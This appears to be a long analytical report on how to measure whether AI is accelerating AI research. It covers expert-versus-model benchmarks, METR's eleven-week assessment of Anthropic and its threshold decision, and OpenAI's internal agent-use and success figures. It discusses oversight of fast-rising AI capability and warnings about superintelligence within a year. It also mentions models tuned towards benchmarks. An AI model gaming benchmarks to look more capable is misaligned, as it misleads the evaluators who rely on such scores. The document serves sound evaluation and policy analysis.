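To separate this skill from programming, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test described an experiment in words, and a second agent, always built on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent. They had recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not allow them to use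 AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and only the best attempt counted.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker one and work out how much computing each attempt needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours ÷ model's GPU-hours, at the same score

If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean across problems, so a 4 on one problem and a quarter on another average out to 1. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3, which means it typically needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the multipliers differed greatly between problems.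 Opus 5.5 was probably better than the experts on this measure, but how much better is uncertain.

The multiplier measures how fast a model reaches a given result, and it can rise quickly while the quality of the best results rises slowly. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the compute used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

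It is less clear which way lab conditions would have moved this result. The fixed coding agent could have held a model back by hiding the details of its experiments. But when Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do the coding agent's job as well as its own, its multiplier was 0.80 instead of 0.84, a difference well within the noise. More thinking may help. When they made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the data are also consistent with no gain. The extra reasoning added roughly 50 per cent to the cost, which a lab could easily afford.

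A cluster would change the task as well as the amount of compute. A model with one chip runs one experiment at a time and learns from each result before choosing the next, whereas a model with 1,000 chips must choose many experiments before seeing any results. A model that is good at choosing experiments one at a time may be better or worse at choosing many at once.

Using the lab's own research problems could also put the model at a disadvantage. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. This does little harm on small problems with quick and precise scores, but on a large training run, a lab might spend weeks following up an improvement that was only noise.

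### Why a high score can mislead

Supporters of the lab baseline worry that closed tests make AI look less capable than it is, but these tests can also make it look more capable. To score a task automatically, evaluators must first decide what the problem is, what counts as progress and how to measure it. The AI is therefore not tested on these decisions, which are a large part of research.

AI developers also train their models on the same kind of task. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to good ones, so the method works best where a computer can check the answer. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and coding for this reason. A choice of research direction can't be checked this way, or can be checked only years later. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that developers sometimes train models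 towards particular benchmarks.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this argument. On four of their problems, they withheld the scoring rule and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the human experts had worked with the scoring rule. But both multipliers fell by more than half, as one would expect if a clear score leaves the model less of a researcher's work to do.

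Tests that leave more of the judgement to the agent support the same conclusion. In November 2026 the startup Synthetic Sciences presented a benchmark of 25 research problems, 15 of them public, for which agents must devise their own measures of progress. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that agents had 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and that none of five leading models reached the high-performance level on any problem. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 0.523. The article gives no scores for human experts, so readers cannot tell whether a good researcher would have reached that level in 12 hours.

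METR's latest tests included some tasks with no automatic score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers to judge. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

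How much this matters depends on what research at a frontier lab consists of. Some of it closely resembles a scored task, such as making a training program run faster without changing its output. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents have beaten human experts at such work, including training small language models more quickly. They also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of that development is optimisation against a clear measure, then high scores on such tasks are a fair warning and a rejected conference paper is irrelevant.

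Novelty may matter less than it seems. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found none with a truly new component. Most combined known techniques or adjusted existing ones. The human experts did not invent anything new in their attempts either, so a lack of invention in a 40-hour test can't show that the models are less inventive than people.

### The reply from the lab baseline

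Supporters of the lab baseline can accept all these results and still reject the conclusion that the models are safe. A model that fails without the lab's code, tools and colleagues might still succeed with them. Tests under equal conditions measure only how an agent compares with an expert when both lack those resources.

The reply is strongest where the lab would help the agent more than the expert, because the inference from failure assumes that this does not happen. Good researchers already know to repeat a run before believing a small gain. A lab could write software that repeats every promising run five times and discards any gain within the normal variation between runs. This would help the expert little but correct one of the agent's worst habits, so the gap between them would shrink without any change to the model.

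Better monitoring might likewise have rescued several of the failed runs in ResearchGym. A similar rescue is less likely for the two Claude Opus 4.8 runs that Kirgis and colleagues graded, because those agents already had money, working equipment and written criticism, and used them badly. For those runs, the reply depends on the colleague, since a person who told the agent when to start again would have supplied what it lacked.

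Supporters of fixed tests can partly answer their critics by including more of a lab's work and resources in the tests. OpenRSI, an open research project, has published a preview of planned tests in which agents work on real model-development projects against a fixed score. Its largest sample task allows 20,864 H100-hours per run, more than 500 times the budget in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. Tests of this size would weaken the objection that closed tests give agents too little compute, though few groups could afford to repeat them.

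Code and colleagues are harder to include. Labs keep their code private, and although some evaluators have built tests from it, outsiders can't rerun those tests without access to the code. Colleagues also vary. If one agent's helper spots a bug that another agent's helper misses, the two agents no longer face the same test. An evaluator could give the helpers a script, but that would remove much of the judgement that makes a good colleague useful.

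## The case for measuring the pace of research directly

Even a closed test with more chips and a scripted colleague would measure only how well an agent does research tasks. The evaluator would still have to estimate how much that performance speeds up AI progress, and supporters of direct measurement distrust this estimate. They argue that if the danger is progress too fast for people to oversee, evaluators should measure the pace of progress at the company where it is happening.

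An agent can succeed at a research task without speeding up the company's progress. In the example of the training texts, an agent might find a better ordering in a day when a researcher would have needed a week. But the trials on larger models would still take as long as before, and the team in charge of the next core model might reject the change. The researcher would then be much more productive without the next model arriving any sooner. Conversely, if AI saves hundreds of staff an hour here and there on jobs that no test covers, the company may speed up even though its agents fail every test.

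In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted with emoji reactions on Slack and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so treating the poll as a measure of acceleration would have given a figure about six times too high.

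Direct measurement can also catch a speed-up that falls short of full automation. A company that asks only whether AI can replace its researchers could miss a doubling in its pace of progress. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence supported it. METR thought the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

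### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main example of direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR employees worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as many hours as two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's longer list, which includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's performance.

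METR based its assessment on records and conversations. It did not set the models any tasks, and it neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased ones. The assessment therefore can't show what a particular model would do if given a computing cluster for a week. It covers the company as a whole, including its people, chips and methods as well as its AI.

Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and redact anything not public. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

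### Turning many benchmarks into one trend

To find out whether progress has doubled in speed, evaluators need a scale that covers both old and new models. No single benchmark can provide one for long. A test that was hard in 2024 may be too easy to separate the models of 2026, and older models may have no scores on the newest tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI.

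Both rest on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model *m* an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *k* is 1, a model one unit more able should score 73 per cent, and a model one unit less able 27 per cent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to take every benchmark, because a model that took both an old benchmark and a new one links the two. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, says that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks are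 internal, and they have too few links to the public ones for Anthropic's scores to be directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Any one model's score is uncertain. On the public index, Epoch AI puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.29, with an interval from 129.85 to 138.73. The February 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which held the record among models without extended reasoning, scored 135.80. The difference of about 1.5 points is well inside the older model's interval. Two models released a few months apart therefore can't reliably show how fast progress is going, though a trend through many models can.

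To look for acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a date *T*:

before *T*: score = *a* + *b*₁*t*

after *T*: score = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂(*t* − *T*)

acceleration = *b*₂ ÷ *b*₁

If models gained 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9. The result depends on where the analyst puts the break, and someone who tries enough dates will by chance find one where the slope seems to change. In its work on whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI guards against this with a statistical criterion that penalises each extra parameter, so the software keeps a single straight line unless a break improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch AI also tries several curves, including an exponential one. The choice matters for forecasts, because two straight lines imply that progress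 changed speed once, while an exponential curve implies that it keeps getting faster.

### About twice as fast

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
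| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval for the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, and the assumptions turned out to matter more.

Ability has no natural unit, so any measured change in its rate of growth depends on the scale used. Suppose a lab's best model scores 100, 110, 120 and then 140 in four successive years. The yearly gain has doubled, from 10 points to 20. But an analyst who assumes that the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty might give the last model 131, so that the gain grew by a factor of 1.1. One who assumes they are further apart might give it 149, for a factor of 2.9. All three scales rank the models in the same order. METR's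 range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from varying this kind of assumption, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Better measurement of individual models would not settle which assumption is right.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR offered two explanations for why it is lower than Anthropic's. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which could make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so including their scores would partly hide a real change at Anthropic.

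Pooling companies' figures can also make growth seem to accelerate when no single company has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue, which people sometimes use as another sign of the pace of AI. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he counted grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic made up a growing share of it. This is a good reason to measure each company separately, as METR did, even though that leaves fewer models to measure.

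Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure is disputed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), for example, puts AI's share below half after counting the extra computing power for experiments.

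Most of AI's contribution seems to have come through helping people. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more. A test of full automation would miss this kind of speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

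### What unreleased models add to the trend

An outsider could have drawn a similar graph from public models alone, but Mowshowitz points out that the public scores were consistent with a less worrying explanation, in which scores jumped once at Claude Mythos Preview and then improved at the old rate. Adding the newer internal models' scores made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

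Figures that Anthropic gave when it released Claude Opus 4.7 show why a few more models make such a difference. Its earlier leading models had gained about 13.6 points a year on its index, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. Either a one-off jump of 5.8 points or a doubling of the rate of improvement five months earlier could explain this, since the doubling would have put the model 5.7 points above the trend (13.6 × 5/12). A year after the change, the best model would still be 5.8 points above the old trend if there had been a one-off jump, but 13.6 points above it if the rate had doubled. Only results from later models can show which explanation is right, and in the autumn of 2026 some of those models were still inside the company.

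Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was the weaker model and was only about one point above the old line. Its position doesn't indicate a return to normal, because it doesn't show how fast the company's best model was improving. Anthropic's calculation of the slope left Opus 4.7 out.

A model that has never gone on sale has no release date, so METR used the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Mythos Preview reached staff 42 days before Anthropic announced it. The old line rises 13.6 points a year, so dating the model by its announcement would reduce its lead over that line by about 1.6 points. Mixing the two kinds of date could create or hide some apparent acceleration.

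The unreleased models lend some support to the lab baseline. Both sides think that outsiders who test only public models will be late to notice a change. Given access to the lab, supporters of the lab baseline would give a model a research task with the lab's resources, while supporters of direct measurement would track how quickly the models were getting better.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

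Anthropic's threshold for AI research capability can be met if the pace of progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to automation, so measuring the pace gives direct evidence of whether the threshold has been met. The company's position changed several times between August and November 2026.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring too close to the maximum for further gains to show. METR later saw the private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa describes its central estimate as a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible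 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a company that reports only whether it is above or below two implies more precision than its data support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

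In the first week of November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She compared METR's public findings with the two conditions in Anthropic's policy. Progress was about twice as fast as before, and AI was plausibly responsible for most of the increase.

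Her reading is reasonable, but the comparison is inexact because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, whereas METR compared recent progress with one particular period. Brinsa notes that this period may have been slow for Anthropic, in which case twice its rate could be less than twice the fastest. But any help that AI was already giving in 2025 would have raised the earlier rate and made the acceleration look smaller. The policy's wording supports Cotra, since Anthropic need only *expect* the doubling, not observe it, and automation need only be a plausible cause.

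Anthropic soon reached the same view in a different way. On 10 November it filed a second amendment saying it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

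Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. They also show a limit of direct measurement, since a company can find that its research has sped up without learning which model is responsible or whether holding back the next one would slow it down. The pace of research at Anthropic is also weak evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

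### A measurement that comes late

Critics object that a change in the pace of progress becomes visible only after it has happened. Evaluators need several models to establish a new slope, and a lab takes months to produce them. METR put the start of the acceleration around October 2025 and published its estimate thirteen months later. An evaluator can run a closed test on a single new model within days, before most of the company's staff have used it.

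The delay matters more if progress is speeding up further. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. An evaluator who needs a year of data to confirm each change of speed would then confirm this one too late for anyone to act on it. The acceleration may not compound, and Cotra only describes what would follow if it did, but a warning system should work in that case too.

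Supporters can reply that most of the delay came from getting the information out of the company. The private version of the August report already contained an indicator that implied an acceleration of 1.97. Someone with regular access to such data would have learned in the summer what the public learned in November. Leading indicators of this kind, such as how efficiently a lab trains its models, can change before a finished model shows the benefit. If new models also start to appear more often, evaluators will need less time to collect enough of them.

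This reply gives up part of the appeal of direct measurement. Supporters wanted to observe acceleration instead of inferring it, but a leading indicator still requires inference. Anthropic's decision of 10 November moved even further from observation, since it relied on expectations about future models. Forecasts in this field can be far off. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

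An early estimate that is often wrong may be better than an accurate one that comes too late, depending on what people do with it. A false alarm does little harm if crossing the threshold requires a company to write a report and tighten its security. But if the company has to stop development for months, it will want more certainty, which will take longer to get.

### Progress on which tasks

METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, because those are what benchmarks measure. A company could double its progress on tasks with clear answers without its models improving any faster at choosing research directions. METR considers the link between its figures and broader real-world ability uncertain.

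This objection is weaker against a change in pace than against a single score. Suppose that 30 per cent of every year's gain on the index comes from training towards benchmarks and has no wider use. The slopes before and after the break are both too steep, but by the same proportion, so their ratio is still correct. The ratio is wrong only if the useless share changes. If that share rose from 10 to 40 per cent, an apparent 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.3-fold (1.9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9). That is a large rise, but not an absurd one for a period when labs greatly expanded training on tasks that a computer can check. The index alone can't rule it out, but a critic would have to show that it happened.

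Saturation is a separate problem. Under the index's formula, a model five units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 99.3 per cent, and a model six units above it 99.8 per cent. One mislabelled question could hide that one-unit difference in ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the index is least reliable for its newest models, which determine the slope after the break. Harder benchmarks would help, but as tasks get harder, evaluators have more trouble writing problems whose answers they can check.

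Besides the index, METR looked at measurements taken during training and asked researchers how their work had changed. If this evidence agreed with the benchmarks, the conclusion would be much safer than if it rested on the index alone. Readers have to rely on METR's own account of how far the evidence agreed.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Several of these would help address the objections above. For example, estimates of algorithmic progress could show whether Anthropic had become better at training models in general or only at raising benchmark scores.

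Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason is a serious one for anyone worried about acceleration, since publishing details that helped competitors go faster would add to the danger the report described. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which would have commercial reasons to keep the same details secret.

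The agreement gave readers some protection by giving METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on them. METR used that right, although it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they would not have known from Anthropic's public report in August.

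Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. A different team with the same documents might have estimated 1.5 or 2.5.

Readers can examine the index, the method and the choice of dates to judge whether 1.9 is a fair summary of the benchmark scores. Other defensible choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and readers can't check why METR settled on "about twice", because METR based that judgement partly on evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen.

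## What a lab supplies that a test usually does not

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows a trend but gives little detail about the resources an agent has inside the company. OpenAI has published more on this in two reports. The first, in September 2026, described its researchers' use of AI and introduced its figures on agent workdays. The second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. Together they let readers compare a lab with outside tests one resource at a time. A large difference in a resource supports the lab baseline only if closing it would change what the AI achieves, and there is much less evidence of that than of the difference itself.

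### Spending on running agents

An agent costs money for as long as it works, because its model processes text at every step. OpenAI values its researchers' use of coding agents at API prices, the rates outside developers pay. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used these agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

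The figures kept rising through the autumn. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a median of $2,400 a day for October. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

| | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Median agent use per researcher per day | More than $600 | $2,400 |
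| Heavy users, per day | More than $7,000 (90th percentile) | Up to $23,000 |
| Agent running time | 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour | 5.7 workdays per researcher per day |

The median roughly quadrupled in about two months, which fits the trend Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Any statement about "lab conditions" therefore needs a date, since a test that matched the median researcher in August would have fallen well short by October.

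Spending also varies within the company. Fortune reports that heavy users spent more than ten times as much as the typical researcher in August, and suggests that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median person in these figures may not run experiments.

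API prices are probably higher than OpenAI's cost of running its own models, but they are the right unit for comparing the company with outside testers, who have to pay something close to them. The ResearchGym runs had $10 of model use for 12 hours. Half a day at OpenAI's October median is $1,200, 120 times as much. The gap is much smaller for Kirgis and colleagues, who allowed $3,000 over six days.

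Whether more money would have helped depends on the agent. ResearchGym's agent did no better with a second $10. Two of the three agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their budget unspent, while the third ran out. None of these trials gave an agent a budget close to a heavy OpenAI user's, so they can't show what would happen at that level. They do show that an agent needs some skill to turn money into better research. At OpenAI, spending and success rates both rose during 2026, but the models also improved over those months, so we can't credit the rise in success to spending alone.

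In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are as productive as ten without them, each of the six does the work of about 1.7 people. This estimate is based on opinions about a hypothetical trade, and it covers models, tools and spending together.

### Experiment compute

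Experiment compute comes on top of the money for running agents, and the amount varies enormously between tests. A ResearchGym run had 12 GPU-hours, an attempt in Jaffe and Sherburn's study had 40, and Epoch AI allowed 3,000 when it tried to have agents invent a training method.

OpenAI does not say how many GPU-hours a typical researcher gets, so outsiders cannot calculate the size of this gap. It does say that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose as well, but OpenAI cautions that its available compute also grew significantly over the period.

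Suppose a team can program 10 experiments a week and has enough chips to run 15. If agents raise the number it can program to 40, the team will still run only 15, the most its chips allow. If the company also doubles the team's chips, the team will run 30. That is three times the original number, but agents alone would have raised it by only half, and chips alone would not have raised it at all. Someone who saw only that the number rose from 10 to 30 could easily credit the agents with the whole increase.

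OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink. It also warns that the tasks AI is worst at will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments. Compute is also a condition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes a trend that would lead to AI that can design its own successor if the trend continues far enough and the AI has "enough compute".

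More compute clearly helps with some research, since an agent with one GPU can't check whether a gain holds in a large model. It is uncertain whether more compute also helps an agent find a good idea. Epoch AI's agents had 250 times the GPU-hours of a ResearchGym run and used some of them trying to get good results by luck.

A lab could supply the missing evidence by running a trial in which the same agent tackles the same problem with, say, 40, 400 and 4,000 GPU-hours. More information on how labs divide their chips would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things for the public, one of which is how labs allocate compute.

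### Unreleased models

Outside testers usually work with models that anyone can buy. Lab staff may have a better model, as Anthropic's staff did for six weeks before the company announced Claude Mythos Preview.

A six-week lead matters more when models are improving quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that compute efficiency doubled every three months. At that rate, a model 42 days ahead would be about 1.4 times as efficient with its experiments. They found that the quality of final results doubled every 15 months, so the same lead would raise quality by only about 7 per cent. Both rates are averages, and a single new model can be much further ahead than these figures imply.

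OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in coming up with ideas would last. A stronger model may explain the change between versions, but researchers were also running far more agents by then and had more practice using them.

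Lack of access to unreleased models is the easiest gap for an outside evaluator to close, because it takes only the lab's permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that between March and June METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study their capabilities, their alignment and how well the companies monitored them. An evaluator with that access could run a fixed test on a model months before its public release. For its later assessment of Anthropic, METR had only the unreleased models' scores.

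### Private code and internal tools

A lab's code can save an agent a lot of work, as the ready-made difficulty scorer did in the example of the training texts. Records of past experiments help in the same way.

OpenAI has some evidence that agents make good use of its internal systems. Its staff report that the agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring a broken experiment. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

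An office hour could also be empty because documentation improved or systems became more reliable, but the pattern fits OpenAI's data on how researchers use agents. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, that category had grown, and technical help and run monitoring had also grown notably.

Private code can also make the work harder. Public tests tend to use small, tidy programs and widely used libraries, many of which will have appeared in a model's training data. A lab's code may be enormous, poorly documented and unlike any public code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished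 models for their users. Both kinds of work happen inside the same company with the same privileged access, so that access was evidently not enough to make the agents good at everything.

An agent that moves from a test into a lab gains information and tools but also faces a more difficult environment. Supporters of the lab baseline tend to emphasise the added information and tools. The harder environment could have just as large an effect, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two.

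### Many agents at once

Most tests put one agent on one problem. But at OpenAI in October, more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI's September report counts the agents a person starts and the subagents those agents start.

Until June 2026, the total running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation was less than the total working time of its people. By mid-August it was 3.1 times as much, or about 25 agent-hours for each person's eight-hour workday. That is roughly one agent running day and night for every person at work. In October the ratio was 5.7, or about 46 agent-hours per workday, which is nearly two such agents per person.

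An agent's running time is a poor guide to its output. Six hours count the same whether the agent spends them waiting for a job to finish, pursuing a bad idea, or fixing an important bug. OpenAI doesn't claim that 3.1 times as much agent time yields 3.1 times as much science, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company has not shown this.

Having many agents should help most when the work divides into independent pieces and somebody can check each result easily. Ten agents can try ten ways to speed up a program, and someone can time the results to find the fastest. For a vaguer problem, someone has to read ten reports and decide which to believe. OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgement, and both problems get worse as the number of reports grows. ResearchGym's agent also did worse when it managed several experiments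 at once, although it was an older model.

Errors can spread as well. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Mathematics has unusually good methods for catching such mistakes. In AI research, a team might build on a false result for weeks before a large training run exposed it.

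### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's reports also include an estimate of how often agents finish the work researchers give them, which most accounts of internal use lack. The November report counts tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

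Agents improved rapidly over the seven months, with a larger proportional gain on the longer tasks. But in October, agents working alone still failed to finish about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day, even with private code, plentiful compute and some of the best models in existence.

According to the September report, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. The overall success rate was therefore much higher than the rate at which agents succeeded alone. How much of that difference to credit to the AI is a separate dispute.

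In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the success rates, because a system can complete some three-day tasks without completing most of them, and because the definition allows for human direction. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

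OpenAI's success rates are less reliable than test scores. Nobody set the tasks in advance or wrote a scoring rule for them. For the September report, an AI agent read records of past sessions and classified each as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, this method would give a success rate of 50 per cent, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

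The mix of tasks changed too, as The Rundown AI notes, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of serving-code tasks. A researcher who delegates equal numbers of each will see a success rate of 52 per cent. If the researcher then delegates four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the rate will rise to 68 per cent, though the agents are no better than before. OpenAI's agents almost certainly did improve between March and October, but the table can't show by how much.

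Closed tests handle task length more carefully. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 170 tasks, including those in RE-Bench, and estimated each task's length from the time taken by skilled people who knew the field but had no background on the particular task. OpenAI estimates how long a person would have needed. A task that takes four hours for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code might take a skilled outsider two days, so a success rate on "four-hour" tasks inside the company is not directly comparable with one from a public test.

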